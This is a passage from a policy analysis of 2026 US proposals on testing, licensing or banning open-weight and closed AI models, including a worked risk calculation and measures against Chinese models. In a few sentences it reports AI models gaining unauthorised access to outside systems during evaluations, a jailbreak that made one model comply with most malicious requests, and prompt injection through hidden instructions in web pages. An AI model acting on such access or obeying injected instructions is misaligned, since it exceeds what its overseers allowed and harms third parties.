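All these accounts rely on anonymous sources. They are compatible if the definition reported by Axios is right, because a programme for closed models leaves out open ones from every country. A model's nationality also makes little practical difference while the programme is voluntary, but it would matter much more if the government made testing compulsory. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the programme was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

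The letter may have influenced the decision, which came 11 days later, but the timing does not prove it. Kratsios had defended open models before the letter appeared.

The exemption is hard to rely on because the review framework is secret. Companies had marked up an earlier draft, but by September they were essentially working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers had largely been absent even from the preview. A developer that was not at the preview cannot check, for example, whether a model counts as closed if it is available only as a service for some days before its weights are released.

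### Whether the exemption makes sense

Supporters of the exemption argue that open-weight and closed models need different treatment. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) points to their different lifecycles and security properties, and predicts that treating them identically would add paperwork without giving equal protection.

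The difference in lifecycles is also a reason to test open-weight models before release. Nobody can recall the weights afterward, so this testing matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed model with the same abilities.

A better justification is that open-weight models have been less capable of cyberattacks, as the July evaluation of Kimi K3 found. But if the six-to-seven-month lag that Epoch AI estimated for cyber capabilities held, an open-weight model would match Fable 5 around the end of 2026. An exemption based on weaker capabilities would then need a limit.

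### The incentive to publish weights

The review applies to closed models, and a developer can avoid it by publishing the weights. According to Axios, a company that takes part has to restrict its own employees' access to the model for up to 30 days, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Participation is voluntary, but industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged later.

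In the economic model discussed earlier, these burdens correspond to the penalty on developers that stay closed. They are probably far too small to make OpenAI or Anthropic publish their best models. A 30-day delay postpones income, whereas publishing a model lets other companies sell it from the first day.

The exemption could matter more to a company that doesn't rely on selling access to its models. Nvidia benefits when more people need chips, and Amazon can charge customers for running a model that it gives away. If either company built a state-of-the-art model and was undecided about releasing the weights, avoiding the review would be one more reason to release them.

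Open-weight developers also gain when closed models come out later. A full 30-day delay would shorten the closed models' lead by a month, and by Raschka's measure that lead was about three months in early December. Later closed releases help Chinese publishers as much as American ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

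The exemption could also discourage staged release. If a model counts as closed while it is available only as a service, a developer could avoid review by publishing the weights immediately. That would remove the period in which others can test the model before anyone can download it, as happened with Kimi K3.

The review may also benefit closed developers by making their models appear to have government approval. Smaller and open-source laboratories fear that this will entrench those models, Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune. Customers cannot easily judge what such approval is worth because the tests are classified. The federal centre that helped test Kimi K3 has also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026).

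### Releases since August

No release so far clearly shows a developer responding to the exemption. Meta published Muse Glimmer on 10 August, six days after the meeting, but it must have planned the model earlier. Muse Glimmer is also small enough to run on a laptop, so it was unlikely to count as state of the art. Ramkumar's sources thought that even Meta's most powerful models might fall outside the review.

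Amazon's Ergo is a better candidate because it is the strongest American open-weight model. But it trailed the leading closed models by almost six months, so it would probably have avoided the review even if Amazon had kept it closed.

The leading laboratories have kept their best models closed. OpenAI submitted its closed model Astra for review, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says the laboratories do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. The think tank proposes antitrust protection for laboratories that release open weights on a regular schedule, which suggests it considers the existing incentives too weak.

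### Whether the exemption still stands

Officials never presented the exemption as permanent. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) cited people familiar with the August meeting as saying that the administration was considering adding open-weight models later. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a Wired report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. Since the review doesn't cover less capable models anyway, this change would leave the exemption with no practical effect.

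No one has publicly confirmed whether the White House made or abandoned this change. The exemption therefore appears to stand as of early December 2026, but the framework is unpublished, so it could change without outsiders noticing.

In September the White House made a further request about closed models, asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest ones to the British testing institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An official said the policy was for the US to test every new frontier model first.

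On 29 September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate voluntary accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

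The accord binds companies to general safety practices, so it could affect how Meta and Nvidia prepare open-weight releases even while the government's review exempts them. The promised controls include monitoring models during deployment, which neither company can do when customers run the weights on their own machines.

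## Proposals to apply safety tests or bans to open and closed models alike

The White House exempted open weights from its review, but several other American proposals from 2026 make no such exception. Some would require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, some would let the government block a release, and one would ban the most advanced models outright. None had become law by early December 2026.

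The same rule can still affect open and closed models very differently, because only the developer of a closed model can comply by controlling who uses the model and how.

### Anthropic's proposals

In late July 2026, days after the industry's open letter against restrictions, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought that forbidding American businesses to use such models would do little for safety, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

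Amodei instead proposes mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The requirement would apply to "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", and exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. He also wants tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation. He accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

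The July statement sets no threshold and names no agency. Anthropic (2026) was more specific in its June *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework's duties would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would also have to publish a summary of the results and regularly hire an independent evaluator.

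These thresholds do not quite match the July statement. By the earlier estimates, Kimi K3 exceeds the compute threshold, but Moonshot appears to earn less than $500 million, so the framework would probably cover the company only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research and development. One of the strongest open-weight models could therefore fall outside a rule meant for all capable models. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

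The framework also offers options for blocking dangerous models. Under one, a government agency could act if the risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that a developer's models, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could impose fines, forbid the developer to deploy further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go through a court, or bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

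Most of these remedies apply after deployment, which is too late for a model whose weights are already public. Testing before release, as Amodei proposed in July, would solve this only if the agency could also block the release.

One provision does depend on how a model is released. It would require a developer to publish a new system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, if it deployed a model with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. A company that sold a model as a service and later published the weights would probably have to publish a new card.

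Amodei wrote in a June essay that transparency laws and similar measures were not enough, but had felt like all that was possible. In November he outlined stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Training comes before any decision about release, so the power to block it would affect open and closed developers more equally than a test at release would.

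OpenAI's rival plan would impose weaker controls. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the strength of such a requirement depends on the centre's capacity to keep up. A late result is much more useful for a closed model, which the developer can still change or withdraw.

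### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has three sponsors from each party. It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and has no exemption for open weights. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, a developer that had sold the model only as a service would have to publish a new report by the day it released the weights.

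Heavier duties, including a yearly outside audit, apply to developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. They would therefore cover many companies that spend heavily on training and give the models away. California's higher revenue threshold exempts those companies.

The very largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to check at least every six months that their precautions are adequate. Precautions are adequate under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test allows arguments for publishing a model's weights, because open weights can increase the benefits as well as the risk.

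The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. An order could target a particular "channel of access", so the Secretary could forbid a model's publication but leave the paid service running. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

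Such an order would automatically cover fine-tuned and merged versions of the model, as well as later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A hosting company working with the developer might have to stop, while someone working independently who had already downloaded the weights could apparently continue.

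The bill would also protect developers by making its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the June letter to Anthropic, a final order would have to explain the danger in writing. The developer could have a hearing and then go to court.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some companies to be able to stop a model, cut off individual users and shut the model down. These duties would apply only to a company that offers a model through an interface or hosted service and earns at least $500 million a year from it, and only if the computing power used to develop the model cost more than $100 million. A publisher that only posted weights would have no duties, but a large cloud company that ran the same weights for customers might. The Department of Homeland Security could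 change these definitions, and would have to consider how developers make weights available.

### The Senate's duty of care

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government would gain some power to block unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The plan would also stop states from enforcing some of their own laws on these risks.

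*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) describes a bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. President Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign the bill.

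*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that the negotiators had published no text and disagreed over who should run the tests. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate plan to address catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The effect on open weights would depend on the meaning of "reasonable", as it did with SB 1047. A publisher could argue that it had taken every precaution possible for a downloadable model, and the government could counter that keeping the weights private was also a possible precaution. The courts would have to settle that question unless Congress did so in the text.

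### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the broadest proposal in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. One covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The other covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or "can easily be modified" to do so.

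The second definition could cover models that already exist, depending on how officials read "match" and "broad range". The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives a narrower definition, under which a system must exceed human performance across most domains. Casar added that the bill would immediately halt some other capabilities, such as developing biochemical weapons.

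The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. Companies would then need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models. Companies that broke the law could be dissolved, and individuals who broke it could face up to 20 years in prison.

*A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, reports that the ban would cover acquiring and distributing superintelligent systems as well as developing and deploying them. The first two matter most for open weights, because someone who downloaded a banned model, or reposted it after its developer had taken it down, could break the law. The phrase about modification also matters more for open weights, because anyone can try to improve a published model, while a closed model's developer controls most changes to it. The developer of an open model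 would therefore have to consider what other people might add.

The department could order a dangerous system disconnected or disabled, and it would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. However, it might not be able to find every copy of a published model.

### How one limit can allow a service and forbid publication

A simple calculation shows how an equal rule can have unequal effects. Suppose that C is the number of additional catastrophic attacks expected each year if everyone who wanted to misuse a model received its full help. Let s be the share of that help which gets past the safeguards. The risk from releasing the model is then

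R = C × s

All the numbers below are invented. Suppose 50 people a year would try to use the model for a catastrophic attack, and its full help would give each of them a 1 in 500 chance of carrying out an attack they could not manage without it. Then C = 50 × 1/500 = 0.1 expected attacks a year. The law forbids any release with a risk above 0.01 expected attacks a year, or one every 100 years.

The developer first considers selling the model as a service. Trained refusals and filters block 90 per cent of the harmful help. Monitoring, account bans and staged access block 80 per cent of what remains. So s = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the risk is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. This is a fifth of the limit, so the developer may sell the model.

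The developer then considers publishing the same model's weights. People can remove safeguards from them, so s is close to 1 for determined attackers. The risk is about 0.1, ten times the limit, so publication is illegal even though the rule does not mention openness.

| Risk with full help (C) | Risk as a service | Risk as published weights | What the limit of 0.01 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | Service and publication |
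| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 | Service only |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 | Neither |

With these safeguards, the limit lets a developer offer a model as a service if C is at most 0.5, but publish its weights only if C is at most 0.01. This gap widens as a closed developer's safeguards improve. A publisher can comply only by making the model itself less dangerous, for example by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. Amodei's statement mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training as another possible way to make open weights safer.

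The need for expensive hardware narrows the gap a little. If half of the attackers had to use a hosting company, and hosts blocked 90 per cent of their harmful requests, s would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The risk from publication would be 0.055, still more than five times the limit.

Existing models could matter much more. If attackers could already get 95 per cent of the same help from an equally capable open-weight model, the new release would add a risk of only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and a limit on *added* risk would allow it. Under such a limit, the first company to publish a dangerous model would break the law, but its release could make it legal for a second company to publish a similar one. A foreign release could also make a similar American one legal.

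The FRONTIER Act is unclear on this point. It counts a model's help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", which seems to favour the second publisher. But its exception for public information does not cover information available only from another foundation model.

The case for a single limit is that an attack harms its victims equally whether the attacker used a service or a downloaded file. A looser limit for open weights would accept more expected attacks. In the example, publishing the weights leads to 0.098 more expected attacks a year than offering the model as a service, and supporters of publication would have to show that the benefits justify the difference. They could make that argument under a test that weighs benefits against risks, but not under a fixed risk limit.

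If testers underestimated C by a factor of ten, the real risk from the service would be 0.02, or twice the limit. The developer could then tighten its filters or withdraw the model, but a publisher that made the same mistake could not undo the release.

### Evidence on misuse and added risk

How often this gap would matter depends on how dangerous open-weight models are (the value of C). The July evaluation of Kimi K3 suggests that the model might still have been published under a reasonable limit on cyber risk, but Epoch AI's estimate of the lag between open and closed models implies that open-weight models will match today's closed ones within months.

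Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested a worst case by fine-tuning the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models. A rule that treated open and closed models alike would require this kind of test from a publisher, and here the results supported release. That conclusion relied partly on a comparison with models already available, so the same results might not support release under a limit on total risk.

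Built-in safeguards vary widely between publishers. In September 2025 the American testing centre reported that, when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the comparison. These differences matter most for casual misuse and for services that run a model unchanged.

People also misuse closed models. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The safeguards failed at first, but Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the victims. It could not have done any of this if the attackers had been running the model on their own machines.

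The episode also shows why counts of known misuse are a poor guide. Nobody has similar logs for downloaded models, so a shortage of reports about them may be due to a lack of monitoring as much as a lack of misuse. None of the evidence described here includes a catastrophic attack using an open-weight model.

### Replies from supporters of open weights

**Defenders need capable models too.** On 27 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mozilla and other organisations formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open tools, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for authorised security testing and work with sensitive data (*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, 2026). Security testers have to do many of the same things as attackers, so a service that blocks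 attackers may also block testers.

A closed developer can give vetted defenders special access, as Anthropic did when it restored Mythos 5 for a small group. That helps the organisations it selects, but small companies and volunteer programmers are less likely to be selected.

Amodei rejects the general claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In his example from biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. His argument is weaker for software, where a defender can sometimes find and fix a flaw within days, so tests and limits could reasonably be stricter for biological than for cyber capabilities.

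The industry letter pointed out that closed systems also fail, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, and events soon supported this. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists several cases from 2026 besides the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during outside evaluations, and one of Meta's models hacked another company after a testing mistake gave it internet access. Representative Ted Lieu cited hacks by closed models as a reason to pass his bill quickly (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI Kill Switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

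These accidents happened during testing, so a check at release would have come too late to prevent them. They are a good argument for rules on internal use, which both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework include, but they do not show that publishing the same models would have been safer.

Theft is a more direct problem for the comparison. If someone stole the closed model in the earlier example at the start of the year, its risk would rise from 0.002 to about 0.1, the same as for published weights. With a probability of theft q, the expected risk is

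0.002 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q

This exceeds the limit of 0.01 when q is above about 8 per cent. A fair test would therefore include the chance that a closed model is stolen, because a regulator that assumed perfect security would favour closed models too much.

**Restrictions may send users to less careful publishers.** If American companies cannot publish a model, people who need downloadable weights may choose a foreign one that nobody has tested to the same standard. The result for DeepSeek's R1-0528 shows that a foreign model's safeguards can be much weaker. American users would then lose a safer product. The restriction would do little to hinder attackers if the foreign model were equally capable, though it would at least delay them if that model were much less capable.

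Amodei argues that testing should be global, and he thinks China may cooperate on biological weapons because they endanger it too. Until testing is global, a US-only test would most affect the publishers most willing to follow it.

### Who would gain from mandatory tests

Critics of mandatory testing, including the White House adviser David Sacks, see it as regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to hold back their competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that developers of closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight models. Anthropic was preparing a potential trillion-dollar stock market listing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and cheap alternatives to its models could reduce what investors are willing to pay for its shares.

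Amodei replies that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) also reports that he agrees with the letter that open models can expand access, competition and customer control. He accepts tests of Anthropic's own models and opposes a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, the measure that would most directly help Anthropic's sales.

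Because of the size thresholds, the cost of the tests themselves is unlikely to keep many competitors out, which answers part of the criticism. A startup or university would have no duties under Anthropic's framework, and a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an evaluator.

The risk limit is a bigger threat to competition. A closed laboratory can pay for monitoring until its service meets the limit, but a publisher of open weights has no equivalent option for copies on other people's machines. If a strict limit blocked the best open-weight models, closed laboratories would lose their cheapest competitors, whatever their reasons for supporting the rule. Startups with no obligations under the rule would also lose models to build on.

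Opponents of the tests have commercial interests as well. The chip makers and cloud companies that signed the industry letter would earn money if a dangerous model became popular, while most of the harm from its misuse would fall on other people.

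## Proposed limits on Chinese open-weight models

Amodei opposes banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, but some members of Congress want to ban their use in parts of the economy. The Chinese government is considering limits on what its own developers may send abroad. By early December 2026, the main American measure in force covered only one developer, DeepSeek, and the Chinese limits were still a draft, except for a temporary requirement to register exports.

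### The House committees' recommendations

On 20 November 2026, Republican committee chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigation covered the models' origin and training, possible unauthorised distillation, and whether American firms have an affordable domestic alternative.

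The chairmen do not propose a general ban on private use. Their 12 recommendations, which the Turkish newspaper Yeni Safak summarises, affect different groups:

- Federal agencies could not use Chinese-developed models in their systems, and contractors could not use them in federal contract work.
- Operators of critical infrastructure would have to remove the models from sensitive functions, though they could apparently keep them elsewhere.
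- Recipients of federal cybersecurity grants could not spend the money on them.
- Companies in general would get a standard for identifying where a model comes from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models and components inside a product. American firms that sell training data to Chinese laboratories would face closer scrutiny.

The narrow scope fits what the chairmen wrote to the delivery company DoorDash in July. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen accepted that firms choose these models for practical reasons such as cost and customisation, and wanted tailored safeguards for sensitive uses.

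The largest recommendation for the government itself is a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and guaranteed federal purchases. Developers in the programme would also get lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, considers the programme the best idea in the report, because attempts to hold back Chinese laboratories have not worked as hoped. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby against the training access, which would let competitors distill their models legally.

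### What is in force and what is not

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order took effect on 24 July 2026, but the department did not make it public until 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. It does not apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or national security systems. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies had 60 days from the signing to request an exception. That would put the deadline in September, before the order became public.

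IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the removal requirement also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". An American vendor's helpdesk program could therefore fall under the order if it runs on DeepSeek's weights. Private businesses outside federal contracts can still use DeepSeek.

Several agencies had already restricted DeepSeek. The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking it on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. None of these measures covers Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

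Two older proposals would go further than the DHS order. The No Adversarial AI Act, which Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced in June 2025, would bar agencies from using AI from companies tied to China or other adversaries without special approval, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, drafted a contract clause that would prohibit all foreign AI. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* notes that the draft extends to foreign open-source components, so as worded it would also bar contractors from using Mistral's models.

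The Trump administration has also discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a November 2026 Reuters story in The Straits Times, the aim is to discourage such use without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, but Reuters could not tell whether it was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

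Sanctions over distillation have been threatened and proposed in a bill, but not imposed. In April, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the bill would direct the government to identify offenders in China and Russia and consider two penalties: placement on the Commerce Department's blacklist, the Entity List, and financial sanctions under a 1977 emergency-powers law. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation.

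The two penalties would affect customers differently. The Entity List restricts what Americans may export to a company but does not forbid them to use its products. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, yet anyone can download its GLM models, and Amazon's cloud service offers them. Financial sanctions could forbid Americans to do any business with a developer, which would end paid access and licensing agreements. Their effect on free downloads is less certain, because the 1977 law exempts "informational materials" and no court has decided whether model weights qualify.

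Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, The Star reported in September 2026 (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*).

| Measure | Whom it binds or would bind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion and removal of DeepSeek | Civilian agencies and their contractors | In force |
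| Earlier DeepSeek bans on government devices | Individual agencies and some states | In force |
| Ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and contracts | Agencies and contractors | Proposed |
| GSA clause against foreign AI | GSA contractors | Proposed in draft |
| Removal from sensitive functions | Critical infrastructure operators | Proposed |
| No purchases with cybersecurity grants | Grant recipients | Proposed |
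| Origin standard and AI bill of materials | Potentially all firms | Proposed |
| Public disclosure of Chinese AI use | Companies such as Airbnb | Only discussed |
| Sanctions over distillation | Chinese developers, and indirectly their customers | Threatened by officials, proposed in a bill |
| Promotion of American open-source models | No private user | Proposed in a bill |

### The dependence argument

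The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. A congressional committee warned in 2012 that this equipment was dangerous, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that models could be harder to remove than a radio on a tower, because people copy, adapt and rename them. The report also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

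Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, supports this view. He told Smalley (*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026) that companies and utilities will ignore security to lower their initial costs.

The comparison with Huawei is imperfect because a carrier needs spare parts and software updates from the manufacturer, while a company with a copy of Qwen can run it without further help from Alibaba. The company does depend on Alibaba for new versions. If those stop coming, it has to switch to another model, which is easy if its software only sends questions to a model but expensive if it has spent months fine-tuning one.

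### Which security risks are shown

According to Yeni Safak, the investigation did not establish that the use of Chinese models by Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor's developer Anysphere had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information. Uren calls the discussion of specific risks "a bit handwavy". The chairmen warn that ordinary tests may miss dangerous behaviour in a Chinese model, but Uren replies that this is presumably true of any AI system.

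The best-supported risk is to users' data, which DeepSeek's own service stores in China, where the authorities have wide powers to obtain it. War on the Rocks points out that this risk depends on where the model runs. Most users of Chinese open-weight models run them on machines they control. Customers who use the models through an American hosting company also keep their data away from DeepSeek, although the host can see it.

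DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities. Its evidence was research on DeepSeek's iPhone app, which reveals little about the weights. An American company that runs the weights in its own data centre uses neither the app nor the Chinese servers, but civilian agencies still can't use its product. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* adds that some of the department's privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

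Some risks come from the weights themselves, so self-hosting does not remove them. The Manhattan Institute reports tests in which hidden instructions in a web page or document could hijack Chinese models much more easily than American ones. Several Chinese models also wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. A company can limit the damage by restricting what the model may do. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

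| Risk | Evidence | Does self-hosting remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| User data reaches China | Shown for DeepSeek's own service | Yes, if the system cannot send data out by other means |
| Flaws in the developer's app | Shown for DeepSeek's iPhone app | Yes |
| Hijacking or insecure code | Shown in tests of some models | No, but restrictions reduce the harm |
| Secret behaviour planted by the developer | Inferred | No |
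| Criminals use the model to attack others | Reported in South Korea | No |
| The developer stops publishing or changes its terms | Terms have changed; a stop is a prediction | Only for versions already downloaded |

The South Korean case supports a different policy from the one the chairmen propose. They cite reports that someone broke into several large financial institutions in September and October with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Because the attacker was the one using the model, forbidding American agencies or power companies to use DeepSeek would not have prevented the attack, though the attack might be a reason to restrict the model's publication.

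To address these risks more directly, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release and set testing practices for cloud companies that run models from untrusted developers. Customers could then learn of a fault before building on the model. However, War on the Rocks warns that each added layer of compliance for American hosts may push developers towards services hosted in China, which would create the data risk that self-hosting avoids.

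### Why renamed models are hard to trace

Suppose a start-up downloads a DeepSeek model, fine-tunes it on customer-service conversations and publishes it under a new name. A hosting company offers the renamed model, a software firm builds a helpdesk program on it, and a federal contractor buys the program. The contractor deals only with the software firm, which may not know that the model came from DeepSeek.

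The usual way to identify a file is by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents. DoorDash uses hashes to check that a model file is the one it approved. But a list of restricted models' hashes would not identify fine-tuned versions, because changing a single weight changes the hash. A seller can also edit the text files that name the model and describe its design.

An investigator who has a model's weights can identify its origin more reliably by comparing them with those of known models. Light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so the copy still resembles the original. Longer training or merging several models weakens the resemblance. If the seller offers the model only as a service, the investigator has to rely on its answers. References to Kimi revealed the origin of Cursor's Composer 2, but a more careful company could have removed them.

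Distillation leaves even less evidence of a model's origin. An American developer could train its own model on text generated by Qwen, and the result would contain none of Qwen's weights. It is unclear whether such a model is "Chinese-developed". Conversely, in 2025 DeepSeek published a version of Meta's Llama that it had trained on the outputs of its own R1 model. Composer 2 is also borderline, because its base is Chinese but, by Cursor's account, most of its training was American. A ban would need a definition of "Chinese-developed" that settles all of these cases.

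The DHS order requires contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors have supplied or used DeepSeek products in federal work, and to report any they find within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The standard contract clause defines this as a search for information the company already has, and does not require an audit. In the example above, the contractor could comply by asking the software firm, even if the firm's honest answer was mistaken.

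A firm that had to certify without qualification that it used no Chinese-derived model would have a harder time. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, roughly 70 per cent of derivative models on Hugging Face have a Chinese base. The firm would be safest buying only from large developers that document how they trained their models from the start. That would hurt small companies that sell fine-tuned models, even models with an American base, because they would have to prove where each model came from.

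A bill of materials would help if every seller in the chain passed on accurate information. The disclosure plan also depends on accurate information from sellers, because a company can publish only what its suppliers tell it. A bill of materials would work best for new products, since nobody can add a reliable history to the renamed copies already in use.

Political pressure has already affected Cursor. The company told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor also has a commercial reason to phase them out, since SpaceX, which bought it in August, develops its own Grok models.

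### Beijing's talks and the October draft

In June and early July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce met leading AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Straits Times, says the talks covered both open and closed models, though the limits might apply only to future releases. Officials also discussed treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as an offence under national security law.

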